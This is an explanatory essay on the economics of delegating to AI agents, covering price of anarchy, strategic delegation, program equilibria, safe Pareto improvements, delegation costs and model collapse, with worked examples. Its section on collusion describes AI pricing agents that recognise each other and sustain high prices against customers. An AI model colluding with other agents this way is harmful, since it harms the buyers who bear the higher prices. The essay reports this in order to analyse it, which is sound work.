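A second objection is that real players may not reach any equilibrium. A commentary in Communications of the ACM repeats a remark by the computer scientist Kamal Jain: "If your laptop can't find it then neither can the market." Roughgarden's extension to learners matters partly for this reason. But players who don't reach equilibrium can also do better than they would at equilibrium. Suppose a tenth of Pigou's drivers take the wide road out of habit, so the short road takes 54 minutes. If those drivers get loyal agents, each agent will switch to the short road to save its driver 6 minutes. Once all have switched, the short road takes an hour,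 so the drivers who switched have gained nothing and everyone else arrives 6 minutes later.

Simulations suggest that something similar happens with learning programs. *Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations* (Carissimo, Korecki and Dailisan, 2025) studies a road network in which opening a new link lengthens every journey from 90 minutes to 120 at equilibrium. It cites earlier work in which Q-learners, simple programs that keep a running estimate of how good each option is, did significantly better than the equilibrium, whereas no-regret learners converge to it. More competent agents could therefore leave their owners worse off in games like this one. However, Q-learners are far simpler than current AI systems, and more capable agents might also be better at making deals. Experiments, including some on road choice, can test whether AI agents play closer to equilibrium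 than people do.

### What the ratio leaves out

The price of anarchy depends on what the payoffs include. If Ruth and Omar each had £45,000 in savings, including that money in their payoffs would lower the ratio from 1.25 to about 1.02, although they would still lose £2,000 between them.

The ratio also doesn't show who bears the loss. Suppose a million agents each pick one of a million identical network links at random, which is an equilibrium when the delay on a link equals the number of agents using it. The average delay is just under 2, against a best possible 1, but the delay on the most crowded link is nearly 9 on average. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou scored a network by its most crowded link, which gives a ratio of nearly 9 here. Scoring it by the average delay gives just under 2. With the toll on Pigou's short road, every driver still loses the equivalent of an hour, in time or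 in time and money together, so the whole gain goes to whoever receives the toll. In Trivedi and colleagues' market, users gain nothing by assumption, because the model sets the value of an answer equal to the price the user pays. The 99.2% therefore describes only what the AI providers and the platform share, and the model also leaves out effects on anyone else.

The ratio also doesn't measure how much influence drivers have over the outcome. A dispatcher who assigned every driver a road could bring it down to 1 without consulting any of them. Carissimo and colleagues tested a less direct version, a recommender system that chose which signals the Q-learning drivers saw while they were learning. It assigned no roads directly, but its signals determined which driver took which road and brought the drivers to the lowest average travel time.

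## What happens when people choose what their agents aim at?

The price of anarchy is calculated with the agents' aims held fixed. But principals choose those aims, and they can choose ones that differ from their own. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out in 1960 that sending an unreasonable agent into a negotiation can be rational, because the other side then has to adjust. Economists call this strategic delegation.

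Suppose Ruth publishes an irrevocable order for her agent to fight unless Omar signs a contract giving her £5,900 of the £10,000. If Omar refuses, he gets £4,000 at best, so he signs and keeps £4,100. An ordinary loyal agent could not have secured this deal. If Omar had held out for an even split, it would have accepted, because Ruth prefers £5,000 to the £4,000 she would get from fighting. Ruth gains £900 over an even split because the order commits her agent to a fight she would rather avoid. But if Omar publishes the same order at the same moment, no division satisfies both orders, so the agents fight and each owner gets £4,000.

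Principals often want an agent that is less desperate than they are to reach a deal, but if everyone picks one, they could destroy what they were bargaining over. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, think AI could make this problem worse, because an owner can, in principle, set an AI agent's aims quite freely, while someone who hires a human negotiator has to accept that person's character. They imagine a "preference selection game" in which people first choose their agents' aims and the agents then bargain, which could lead to a "race to the bottom".

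### Two springs and one town

John Vickers brought the idea into the theory of the firm in 1985. *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (Fershtman and Judd, 1987) analyzes what happens when every owner uses it. In its model, owners set their managers' incentives at the same time, and the managers then compete, knowing each other's incentives.

A version without costs shows the mechanism. Vera and Tom each own a spring and sell the water in the same town. If they bring *Q* thousand bottles to market in total, each bottle sells for 1 − *Q* pounds. Each owner has an agent that decides how many bottles to bring, and the agents decide at the same time.

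If Tom's agent brings *t* thousand bottles, Vera's most profitable quantity is (1 − *t*)/2 thousand. Tom's depends on Vera's in the same way, so two loyal agents bring 333 bottles each. The price is 33p and each owner earns £111.

Now suppose Vera tells her agent to count an extra 25p for every bottle it sells. Nobody pays this money; it is only a number in the agent's objective. Her agent will now bring 125 more bottles than a loyal agent would, whatever Tom's agent does. Tom's agent knows this, expects a lower price and brings fewer. Vera's agent ends up bringing 500 bottles and Tom's brings 250, at a price of 25p. Vera earns £125 and Tom earns £62.50.

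Given Tom's 250 bottles, Vera would earn more (£141) if her agent brought only 375. But Tom's agent would not have cut its quantity to 250 if it had expected Vera's agent to bring so few.

Tom can do the same. If Vera's agent counts an extra *v* pounds a bottle and Tom's counts an extra *w*, her agent brings (1 + 2*v* − *w*)/3 thousand bottles and the price is (1 − *v* − *w*)/3. Her profit is the product of the two, which is highest when *v* = (1 − *w*)/4. Tom's profit is likewise highest when *w* = (1 − *v*)/4, so only when each adds 20p can neither gain by changing their own number.

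| | Bottles (Vera, Tom) | Price | Profits (Vera, Tom) | Customers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both agents loyal | 333, 333 | 33p | £111, £111 | £222 |
| Only Vera's agent aggressive | 500, 250 | 25p | £125, £62.50 | £281 |
| Both agents aggressive | 400, 400 | 20p | £80, £80 | £320 |

The owners are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each would be better off if both had loyal agents, but an owner who alone goes back to a loyal agent earns £71 instead of £80. When both distort their agents' aims, the price of anarchy rises from 1.13 to 1.56 if we count only the owners. It falls from 1.13 to 1.04 if we also count the customers' gain, which is what the water is worth to them minus what they pay.

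In Fershtman and Judd's model, owners pay their managers on a mixture of profit and sales revenue, which makes the managers care less about costs. Suppose each bottle costs 20p to produce and the price is 1.20 − *Q* pounds. In equilibrium, both owners tell their managers to ignore costs and maximise revenue, and each again sells 400 bottles and earns £80. If bottles cost less than 20p to produce, owners would even penalise their managers for profit.

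An owner with no competitors has nobody to influence, so wants an agent that simply maximises profit. Fershtman and Judd also prove that the distortion disappears as the number of firms grows. In the springs example, the extra credit is 20p a bottle with two owners, about 9p with ten and 1p with a hundred. Ten owners still lose a lot, since the price is about 1p instead of the 9p that loyal agents would have got.

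### When the agents set prices

The result reverses if the agents choose prices. Suppose Vera and Tom sell flavoured waters that customers regard as different. Each sells, in thousands of bottles, 1 minus their own price plus half of the other's price, with prices in pounds. Two loyal agents each charge 67p, and each owner earns £444.

This time Vera wants a less aggressive agent. If she tells it to count every bottle sold as a cost of 9p, it raises its price, so Tom's agent can safely raise its price too. Vera gains only £2, while Tom gains £16. If both owners give this instruction, prices rise to 73p and each owner earns £463. Customers lose £79 in total, more than double the owners' combined gain of £37.

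The difference comes from how the rival's agent responds. An agent that expects more bottles on the market brings fewer of its own, so its rival gains by looking aggressive. When agents set prices, looking mild is better, because an agent that expects its rival to charge more will raise its own price. Fershtman and Judd expect the same logic to apply wherever agents react to each other. For example, if heavy advertising by one firm would make its rivals advertise less, they expect that firm's owner to reward managers for advertising.

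When rivals can see an agent's objective, an agent that exactly copies its owner's goals need not be the owner's best choice. Fershtman and Judd find that owners who care only about profit will "almost never" tell their managers to maximise it under these conditions. This makes the measures in Sourbut and colleagues' delegation games harder to interpret. Vera's agent would score below 1 on individual alignment because its payoffs differ from hers, even though it follows the instruction she carefully chose. A gap between an agent's goals and its owner's therefore does not prove that the owner has lost control, since the owner may have created the gap to influence rivals.

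### What if nobody can see the instructions?

Vera's extra 25p helps her only if Tom's agent knows about it. If she gives the order in secret, Tom's agent expects a loyal opponent and brings 333 bottles. Her agent brings 458, the price falls to 21p, and she earns £95 instead of £111. Now suppose both agents are openly aggressive and bring 400 bottles each. If Vera can secretly change her agent's instructions, she does best to make it loyal again, so that it brings 300 bottles and earns her £90 instead of £80. Tom can work this out too, so the aggressive equilibrium no longer holds.

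Katz (1991) states in *Game-Playing Agents* that unobservable contracts can't work as commitments if the principal and agent have the same preferences over income and effort, and everyone knows that some contract would solve the ordinary problems between them. Katz thinks these conditions typically fail. For example, an owner may pay commission simply to make a salesperson work harder, and rivals who have never seen the contract can still guess that it includes commission and expect a pushy salesperson. A perfectly loyal AI agent needs no commission, so it probably comes closer to meeting Katz's conditions than a human does, and secret instructions to it should have little strategic effect.

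Fershtman and Judd give three reasons for assuming that managers know each other's incentives: firms rarely change managers' contracts, managers who compete repeatedly will learn what drives their rivals, and each owner wants rivals to know its manager's incentives. The last two reasons apply fairly well to AI agents. The first does not, because an owner can rewrite an agent's instructions in seconds, so rivals have little reason to rely on a published objective unless something commits the owner to it.

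The result also depends on the owners needing their agents' judgement. If demand were perfectly predictable, Vera could order her agent to bring exactly 333 bottles whatever happened, and Tom would gain nothing by trying to influence her agent. The quantities that loyal agents choose would then be an equilibrium again, as would the aggressive ones, and Fershtman and Judd think owners would naturally settle on the equilibrium that pays them both more. They find the aggressive equilibrium plausible mainly when the agent has to react to conditions its owner can't see, which is also the usual reason for having an agent.

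### Almost any bargain can hold

Besides making an agent pushy or mild, published instructions can cap the earnings it aims for. Suppose Vera and Tom each order their agents to secure £125 and give no credit for anything beyond that. If each agent brings 250 bottles, the price is 50p, both owners get their £125, and neither agent has a reason to bring more. Two loyal agents could not keep to this arrangement, because either could earn its owner £141 by bringing 375 bottles while the other still brought 250. Together, Vera and Tom earn £250, which is the most that even a single owner of both springs could earn from the town.

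This simple order leaves other equilibria open, but Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1991) prove a stronger result in *Observable Contracts*. If everyone knows the contracts, every outcome that is Pareto-optimal for the principals can become the unique subgame-perfect equilibrium, meaning the only equilibrium in which each player would still want to follow the plan at every later stage. Results like this are called folk theorems, and they show that a very wide range of outcomes can be equilibria once players can punish or commit. The name comes from the original result, about repeated games, which economists knew before anyone had published it.

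This freedom can remain even when owners can revise their contracts. *Observable and Renegotiable Contracts as Commitments to Cooperate* studies two firms that choose quantities and can renegotiate their managers' contracts before these become common knowledge. The firms can reach any market equilibrium that pays them at least as much as strategic delegation without renegotiation would. For Vera and Tom, this means at least £80 each and as much as the full £250 between them.

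There may also be no equilibrium. Roger Myerson showed in 1982 that this can happen when several principals design incentives at once and their agents have private information. Roberson (2026) explains in *Interacting Principal-Agent Games* that a scheme that gets an agent to report honestly can stop working after an arbitrarily small change in a rival's scheme, so the principals' best responses keep changing. Roberson restores an equilibrium by allowing agents a tiny incentive to deviate, and finds a class of contests in which an exact equilibrium exists. The problem arises because agents might misreport what they know, so it would not affect principals whose agents are perfectly loyal.

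### Agents that can read each other

An owner who delegates to a computer program can show the program to the other side. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) builds a theory on the fact that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. Each player submits a program, which can read the other players' programs before it outputs a move. A program equilibrium is a set of programs in which no player can gain by submitting a different program while the others keep theirs.

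In the bakery example, suppose Ruth and Omar both submit a program that settles if the other program's text is identical to its own and fights otherwise. The texts match, so both agents settle and each owner gets £5,000. If Omar's program differs by even one character, Ruth's agent fights and he gets at most £4,000. He therefore has no reason to change his program, and neither does she. This lets them cooperate in a single-round prisoner's dilemma without a court and without caring about each other.

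Tennenholtz's main theorem extends this to any game. Each player has a threat point, the most they can secure when everyone else tries to keep their payoff low. Omar's is £4,000, since Ruth's agent can always fight. A program equilibrium can produce any combination of payoffs that the players can reach by choosing their moves independently, with or without randomising, as long as nobody gets less than their threat point. The program has separate lines for each player's part in the plan and each player's punishment, so two players can submit the same text and still do different things.

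Unfair plans can also be equilibria. Suppose the common text tells Ruth's agent to fight a third of the time and Omar's always to settle. Ruth then expects £5,667 and Omar £4,000, and he can't expect more by submitting another program. Both sides submitting "always fight" is also an equilibrium. The theorem therefore shows that cooperation is possible, but not which program Ruth and Omar should write.

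Requiring identical code is also brittle, because an extra blank space in one file is enough to prevent cooperation. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) uses provability logic to build programs that can cooperate without matching exactly. The simplest cooperates if it can find a proof that the other program will cooperate with it.

A program could also simulate its opponent and copy the result. Two such programs would simulate each other forever, but a little randomness prevents this. Suppose each agent settles outright 5% of the time and otherwise runs the other's program and copies the result. The chain of simulations eventually reaches a run that settles outright, so both agents always settle. If Omar replaces his program with one that always fights, he expects £4,150 instead of £5,000. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*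 (2025) finds a much wider range of equilibria for simulation-based programs, but shows that they can't achieve every outcome in Tennenholtz's theorem without shared random numbers.

Today's AI agents are poorly suited to this. Hadfield and Koh note that the language models behind them have hundreds of billions of parameters, and that nobody can be sure what such a system is optimising. A rival who read those parameters would learn very little about what the agent will do. Tennenholtz's original program might hold up better than programs that have to understand a rival's code, because it only checks whether two files are identical. For it to work, both owners would have to be willing to run the same model with the same instructions, and someone trustworthy would have to confirm that the files on display are the ones in use.

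### Commitments that depend on commitments

Programs are one example of a commitment device. Kalai, Kalai and colleagues treat lawyers, newspaper advertisements and contracts in the same framework in *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency*. In one example, each spouse in a divorcing couple can hire a tough lawyer, who is always aggressive, hire a flexible one, who cooperates only with another flexible lawyer, or go without a lawyer. Hiring the flexible lawyer is never worse than the alternatives, whatever the other spouse does, and if both hire one, they cooperate.

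Conditional commitments can be circular. If two shops each promise to charge $50 less than the other, no pair of prices keeps both promises. Kalai and colleagues avoid this by letting a commitment device depend only on the other player's device, never on the other player's final move. They also require commitment to be voluntary, so any player can still choose a move in the original game without a device, and the other side cannot react to which move they chose.

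With two players, this is enough to reach every outcome that leaves each player at or above their threat point, including outcomes that need coordinated randomness. Suppose two chains are each deciding whether to open in a small town. If one opens, it earns £10 million and the other earns nothing. If both open, they earn £1 million each. Tossing a coin for the town would give each an expected £5 million, but programs that randomise separately can't do this, and can reach an equal payoff of at most about £2.8 million each. Kalai and colleagues solve this by having each device choose a number between 0 and 1 and combining the two numbers into a lottery that neither side can bias.

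### Improving on a fight without predicting it

When so many outcomes are possible, a principal may be unable to predict which one the agents will reach. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, ask what principals can still do. They assume that players trust their representatives' strategic skill and would by default tell them to play as well as they can. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to those instructions that leaves every player at least as well off as under the default, however the representatives would have played.

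Suppose that in Ruth and Omar's quarrel, each agent can now either insist on £6,000 or accept £4,000. If one insists and the other accepts, they get those amounts, and if both accept, they split the money evenly. If both insist, they go to court, and each owner is left with £2,000. Both agents bring expensive legal teams to court, because an owner whose agent has no legal team is left with £1,000 if the other agent has one. Ruth can't tell whether the agents will reach a deal, since each side's best move depends on what it guesses the other will do.

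The owners could jointly order both agents not to use the legal teams, so that a deadlock goes to a cheap mediator and leaves each owner with £4,500. But if the agents know that a deadlock costs so little, both will insist every time, and an owner who would have got £6,000 now gets £4,500. So the owners would also order the agents to treat a deadlock as though it still left each owner with only £2,000. The agents then face the same choices and payoffs as before, so they should play the same way. If they would have reached a deal, the owners get that same deal, and if they would have gone to court, each owner gets £4,500 instead of £2,000.

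The owners don't have to predict anything except that their agents will treat two identical-looking games in the same way. But each owner must be sure that the other has given the same order, because an agent without lawyers is helpless against one that has them. The method therefore relies on verification, as Tennenholtz's programs do. In *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) study the more general question of when we can tell that one game is better than another without predicting how people will play either.

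*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) considers players who do have beliefs about what their opponents will submit. Their programs can renegotiate: if two programs are heading for a wasteful outcome, they switch to a better one that both accept. Under mild assumptions about beliefs, each player prefers a program that can do this, and ends up with at least the lowest payoff they could get in any efficient outcome. In the quarrel with legal teams, that floor is £4,000, twice what the player would be left with after going to court. The paper also proves that renegotiation does not guarantee more than this floor.

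### Collusion against everyone else

Cooperation between agents helps Ruth and Omar but hurts people buying water. Vera and Tom can each submit the program "if our texts match, bring 250 bottles; otherwise, bring 1,000". A thousand bottles push the price to zero, so if one owner submits anything else, that owner earns nothing. When both submit the program, they earn £125 each, the price rises from 33p to 50p, and the customers' gain drops from £222 to £125. The folk theorems guarantee customers nothing, because they cover only the payoffs of players, and customers submit no program.

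Ordinary business already has versions of this. Kalai and colleagues mention shops that promise to match any competitor's price. The promise removes competitors' reason to undercut, even though it sounds like fierce competition. Earlier models found that it makes the monopoly price the best choice for every seller. *Contractible Contracts in Common Agency Problems* (Szentes, 2009) analyses contracts whose terms depend on the contracts that others offer. Where sellers would otherwise compete efficiently for a buyer, such clauses can let them act together as a monopolist, which is an argument for banning the clauses.

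Agents that meet repeatedly can collude without reading each other's code, because they can punish a price cut in later rounds. In *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems*, Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan (2025) study how well this collusion holds up when one seller sets prices by hand. In their model, *N* sellers repeatedly choose prices between 0 and 1, and the cheapest seller in each round takes the whole market. The AI agents play equilibrium strategies, which may keep the price at 1. One human then stops using their agent and sets prices by trial and error, using a no-regret strategy.

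If that seller was earning no more than the median, the average price falls to at most (ln *N* + 1)/*N*, which is about 0.33 with ten sellers and 0.06 with a hundred. The proof starts from equilibrium, where no seller gains by switching strategy. The human therefore earns no more than the agent did, which in a big market is a small share. But a no-regret seller captures a substantial share of whatever profit the market still offers, however many competitors there are. Both can be true only if little profit is left, so the price must be low. If several sellers defect, the price falls further no matter which sellers they are. With five defectors, it is at most about 0.09.

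This result is encouraging for customers, but it has limits. With two sellers, the bound on the price is 0.85, which is still high. Collina and colleagues also show that if the AI agents can recognise which sellers are human and adapt to them, the price can stay high however many sellers there are. The agents' ability to identify and respond to each other's type, which made cooperation possible in the bakery, also protects the cartel. The model also treats the human as an idealised learner, whereas a real shopkeeper might simply follow the high prices.

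### When only one outcome can survive

A regulator would want to know which markets are immune to these effects. In *Delegation in Strategic Environments and Equilibrium Uniqueness*, Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg (2026) ask when a game still has only one possible outcome if players can hand their moves to an intermediary, such as a platform or a cartel, whose motives are unknown. The answer depends on whether the intermediary can punish players who leave.

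Suppose Ruth and Omar consider handing their dispute to a platform that plans for both sides to settle. If the platform can't punish someone for leaving, Omar leaves, fights and collects £7,000, so the only stable plan is for both to fight. If it can order Ruth's agent to fight whenever Omar leaves, he would get only £4,000 by leaving, so he stays and both settle. Mutual fighting is still possible with punishment, but it is one of many possible outcomes.

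Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg prove that even the strongest intermediary is powerless in exactly one kind of game. In these games, after a suitable rescaling of payoffs, one outcome has a higher total than any other, and each player can guarantee their payoff from it by playing their part, whatever the others do. Any other plan lowers the total, so at least one player would get less than they could guarantee alone and would refuse to join.

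A regulator can use this result to work out how large a fine has to be. Suppose two sellers earn £1,000 each if both charge low prices and £2,000 each if both charge high ones. If only one charges a low price, that seller earns £3,000 and the other earns nothing. A platform that can punish sellers will keep both prices high. Now suppose the regulator fines each high-priced seller slightly more than £1,000. If both charge high prices, each is left with less than £1,000. If only one does, their combined earnings are less than £2,000. Low prices now give the highest total, and each seller can guarantee £1,000 by charging one, so no platform can arrange anything else.

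The conditions are weaker if the intermediary can't punish, and many contests meet them. Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg show that when a two-player contest has an equilibrium in which each side would lose by making any other choice, no intermediary without that power can arrange a different outcome. For example, two litigants who both want to spend less on lawyers can't do so by handing their cases to a shared platform unless the platform can punish whichever of them leaves.

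## What changes when delegating costs almost nothing?

People choose whether to use an agent as well as what it should aim at, and the first choice depends partly on the price. Ruth and Omar fought only because agents had made fighting cheap. Whether cheaper agents leave people better off depends on how each agent affects everyone except its owner.

Suppose ten neighbours deal with the same council office, and each can run an agent that files requests and chases replies. An agent is worth £3 to its owner and costs *k* pounds, but its paperwork slows the office, which costs each of the other nine neighbours 50p. Having an agent doesn't reduce the harm a neighbour suffers from the others' agents, so each neighbour delegates whenever *k* is below 3.

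| Cost of an agent | What the neighbours do | Payoff to each |
|---|---|---|
| £4.00 | nobody delegates | £0 |
| £3.01 | nobody delegates | £0 |
| £2.99 | all ten delegate | −£4.49 |
| £1.00 | all ten delegate | −£2.50 |
| £0 | all ten delegate | −£1.50 |

At £1, delegating brings a neighbour £2 more than not delegating, whatever the others do. All ten therefore delegate, and each loses £2.50 (3 − 1 − 4.50). The outcome jumps at £3, where a fall in price from £3.01 to £2.99 leaves every neighbour £4.49 worse off. Below £3, cheaper agents help, because everyone already has one and now pays less for it. But even if agents were free, the neighbours would be worse off than if nobody had one. The jump is this sharp only because the neighbours are identical. If the agent were worth more to some of them than to others, they would adopt it one at a time as the price fell.

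If each agent instead benefits every other neighbour by 50p, perhaps by reporting faults in the street, all ten people delegate at £1 and get £6.50 each. At £4 nobody delegates, because an agent would leave its owner £1 worse off, even though it would bring the other nine £4.50 between them. If all ten had delegated, each would have got £3.50. In this case too few people delegate at any price between £3 and £7.50, and a lower price can only help.

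### Cheaper searching and bargaining

Shahidi and colleagues base their case for agents on lower transaction costs. An agent can ask many sellers for quotes at once, using computing power instead of a person's time. It can also keep many negotiations open for months, whereas standard bargaining models assume that people want to finish quickly because their time is scarce. In one of the chapter's examples, an agent starts bargaining in January 2026 over a summer 2027 rental. Agents could also steer customers away from phone contracts that don't suit how they use their phones, which would cut the profits that firms make from customers' mistakes.

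Some of the gain would come from arrangements that are impractical today. Economists have known since 1962 how to match two groups, such as workers and employers, so that no worker and employer would both prefer each other to their assigned matches. The method requires everyone to rank their options, and few people would rank thousands of jobs, but an agent could do it from a written description of what its owner wants. Agents could also make awkward questions safe to ask. If every applicant's agent routinely asks an employer every permitted question, asking about maternity leave reveals nothing about the applicant.

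The same chapter describes the council office problem in the job market. When a tailored cover letter takes almost no effort to write, each applicant gains by sending more, but employers then have more to read and find it harder to pick the right person. An earlier draft by Shahidi and colleagues mentions that many firms were receiving several times as many applications as in previous years. Applicants for one job are also rivals for a prize, which adds another source of waste.

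The internet lowered search costs, but sellers' prices largely failed to converge as many economists had expected. When products differ, easier searching can raise prices, because buyers find something that suits them and care less about the prices of alternatives. Sellers might also respond to capable agents by making their prices harder to compare. Shahidi and colleagues leave the net effect on welfare as an empirical question.

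They also give a reason to doubt that delegation will always be nearly free. Copying software costs almost nothing, but if an agent does better with more computing power, owners may spend more on it as the stakes rise.

### An agent that may help the whole group

Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Choose Your Agent*, studied delegation in a setting where one person's delegating might benefit others. In their experiment, 243 people in 81 groups of three traded coloured chips, which were worth different amounts to different players. On each turn one player proposed a swap, such as seven red chips for three green, and the other two privately accepted or declined. If both accepted, one of them, picked at random, made the trade. A game lasted nine turns, and players earned a bonus based on how much they gained.

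Each group played three games in random order, with a different kind of AI help in each. An adviser suggested a move that the player could change, a coach commented on a move the player had drafted, and a delegate chose and made a move that the player could not veto. All three used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Players decided on every turn whether to use the AI, and could not see whether the others had.

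Zhu and colleagues scored each group by its share of the largest total gain that trading could have produced. In an earlier study, groups without AI had reached 53.7%. Access to the delegate raised the score by 8.4 percentage points, while the coach added 2.6 and the adviser 0.6. But when the researchers asked players which kind of help they would choose for another game, 44% picked the adviser, 19% the delegate and 15% the coach, while 21% wanted no AI. Those who preferred the adviser often mentioned keeping control.

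The evidence that delegates help is weak. If the delegate had no effect, a difference of 8.4 points or more would occur about 3% of the time, or 10% after correcting for testing three kinds of help at once. Zhu and colleagues call the result suggestive. The comparison with an earlier study adds uncertainty, as does their own simulation, in which groups made up entirely of AI agents reached 59.5%. Groups with access to the delegate reached about 62%, even though players used it for only about half of their offers. Mixed groups may trade better than all-AI groups, or chance may have inflated the 8.4 points.

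Players also expressed this reluctance more clearly than they acted on it. They used the delegate for 48.5% of their offers, not far below the 54.9% for the adviser.

Zhu and colleagues explain the delegate's advantage by a "human filter". Players changed 29% of the offers they requested from the adviser, more often making the trade smaller than larger, and most players who consulted the coach kept their original offer. But the filter cannot explain much of the gap between the adviser and the delegate. Successful AI offers were nearly equal in number in adviser and delegate games, and they created about the same joint gain per trade (3.20 and 3.29). The difference was larger for offers people wrote themselves, which created 2.68 per trade in adviser games and 3.11 in delegate games.

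In delegate games, players who never used the delegate to make an offer gained 21.6% more than players in games without AI. The researchers interpret this as a spillover, in which the delegate's bolder offers improve trading for everyone. The difference could also be luck, and the researchers concede that good bargainers may have chosen to play for themselves. The adviser games point towards this last explanation, because they had just as many good AI offers, yet players who ignored the adviser showed no such gain.

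If the spillover is real, the chip game resembles the version of the council office in which agents help the neighbours and too few people use them. One reason to expect this is that players can refuse a trade that would hurt them, whereas the neighbours cannot refuse a longer queue. The result might still not carry over to open use of agents because, as Zhu and colleagues point out, players who knew they were dealing with AI might have become more defensive. The model also took about 10 seconds of each 60-second turn, which left less time to consider the adviser's and coach's comments but hardly affected players who had delegated.

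### Who checks the work?

When an agent's work is nearly free, the principal's main burden can become checking it. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) describes five strategies, from most to least demanding: using AI output only as a prompt for one's own reasoning, working through drafts with the AI, auditing its output before use, checking only when the stakes are high, and accepting the output by default. People move between these strategies as they gain trust, notice errors or tire of checking.

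Hila argues that the choice between careful and careless use is a prisoner's dilemma. A careless user outproduces a careful one, but everyone does worse if all are careless than if all are careful. To show how a population can get stuck there, Hila adapts the economist Brian Arthur's account of how an inferior technology can keep its hold on a market:

value of delegating without checking = *P*/*C* + *r* × *n*

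Here *n* is the number of people who delegate this way, *P* is the quality of the result, *C* is the effort it takes, and *r* is the benefit a person gets from one more person working the same way. Quality eventually falls as *n* rises, because undetected errors spread and people become worse at spotting errors.

Hila gives no numbers, but a simple example illustrates the trap. Suppose there are 100 people, and each person's payoff is the quality of their work divided by the effort it takes, plus *r* = 0.02 for each person who works the same way, including themselves. Checked work has a quality of 10 and takes 2 units of effort. Unchecked work takes 1 unit, and its quality starts at 8 and drops by 0.04 for each person who delegates this way. If everyone checks, each person gets 7, and the first to stop gets almost 8. If nobody checks, each gets 6, and a person who goes back to checking alone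 gets about 5. Without the benefit of working like everyone else, unchecked delegation would stop spreading at 75 people, and the other 25 would keep checking.

The dilemma depends on how fast quality falls. If it fell to 6 instead of 4 when everybody delegated, each would get 8, and universal delegation would be the better outcome. Hila assumes the ranking of payoffs that creates the dilemma and offers no data on how fast quality falls. The paper also describes two less pessimistic outcomes. A stubborn minority who care about accuracy may keep checking, or institutions may require people to disclose AI use and submit to audits. Small teams can also agree on standards by talking, which is much harder for a whole society.

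### When AI learns from its own output

The quality of AI work could also fall because a model trained on the output of earlier models can become less varied and less accurate, which researchers call model collapse. Individual checking does not address this problem. *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin, 2026) studies what follows when people choose AI for their own convenience.

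In the paper's collaboration game, people pair up to make something, and each can do their share by hand, leave it to AI or do nothing. In one case, a share done by hand is worth 2.25 to each partner and costs the person who does it 2. Leaving it to AI costs 1.5. A share done by AI is worth as much as one done by hand when hardly anyone uses AI, but its value to each partner falls by 0.1 for every tenth of the population that uses it.

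Without AI, everyone works by hand and gets 2.25 + 2.25 − 2 = 2.5. The first person to use AI saves 0.5 in effort and gets 3, so others follow. Once half the population uses it, an AI share is worth only 1.75 to each partner. A user still saves 0.5 in effort but now loses 0.5 in value, so nobody gains by switching. The user's partner also loses 0.5, which the user doesn't take into account. Everyone ends up with 2.25, less than the 2.5 they got without AI.

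Baumann and colleagues prove that this happens whenever people would do the task without AI and the population then settles into a lasting mix of human and AI work. The result holds no matter how quality declines with use. For tasks that nobody would do by hand, AI raises welfare even if collapse is strong. If a share done by hand were worth only 1.75 to each partner, nobody would spend 2 on it, and AI would raise everyone's payoff from 0 to about 0.38.

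Making AI cheaper doesn't solve the problem at first. Putting lower costs into the paper's formulas gives:

| Cost of an AI share | Population using AI | Payoff to each |
|---|---|---|
| no AI available | 0% | 2.50 |
| 1.5 | 50% | 2.25 |
| 1.2 | 80% | 1.86 |
| 1.0 | 100% | 1.50 |
| 0.5 | 100% | 2.00 |
| 0 | 100% | 2.50 |

As at the council office, the loss is greatest at the price where everyone has just adopted AI. As the price falls further, the savings reduce the loss, but in this case even free AI only brings people back to where they started.

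Habit can make the loss from AI larger if people use the same method for dull tasks, where AI helps, and for valuable ones, where it does harm. In the paper's example, this loss grows from 0.12 to 0.75 as the share of people's time spent on dull tasks rises from 0 to 56%. Above 62.5%, AI produces a gain, because without it people would stop working altogether.

In this model, AI lowers welfare only through collapse. The model holds everything else about AI fixed, so it leaves out improvements in training that might outpace the decline. Baumann and colleagues acknowledge that the decline is difficult to quantify.

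### Which effect is larger?

At the council office, the neighbours gain from universal delegation if each agent benefits its owner, after costs, by more than it harms everyone else combined. If an agent's price is *k* pounds and it costs every other neighbour *h* pounds, each neighbour ends up with 3 − *k* − 9*h* pounds. They gain overall if *h* is below about 22p when agents are £1 each, or below about 33p when agents are free.

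Each fall in price also adds the uses that people value least, since they would have paid more for the others. A job application that someone sends only because it costs a penny is worth about a penny to them, but the employer may spend as long reading it as any other. The savings in transaction costs should therefore outweigh the congestion where agents do things that nobody would otherwise have done, or make deals that each affected person can refuse. Congestion is more likely to outweigh the savings where agents compete for something limited and free, such as an official's attention.

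Shahidi and colleagues expect such charges to spread. Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for websites, already lets site owners charge AI agents for visiting, and social media platforms might charge for each post. At the council office, the right charge is £4.50 per agent, which equals the harm each agent does to the other nine. If agents cost £1 to run, a neighbour whose agent is worth £3 would give it up. A neighbour whose agent is worth £6 would keep it, because the £5 left after running costs is more than the £4.50 charge. That agent's benefit to its owner therefore exceeds the harm it does to the others.

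A charge only works if someone can collect it. A website can, because it can turn visitors away, but in Baumann and colleagues' model the damage reaches people through the training data of future AI systems, which no single owner controls. They propose labelling AI-generated material and recording where data comes from, so that developers can keep that material out of training.

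## What happens in a contest when effort is nearly free?

The neighbours at the council office could choose only whether to have an agent. Often an owner also chooses how hard the agent works, because the agent is in a contest with another owner's agent for a prize only one can win.

Economists study contests because of the waste they can cause. A rent is income above what it takes to get something produced, such as the extra profit from a monopoly licence. Rent-seeking is spending effort to capture such income without creating new wealth. Rent dissipation is the share of the prize's value that contestants together spend competing for it.

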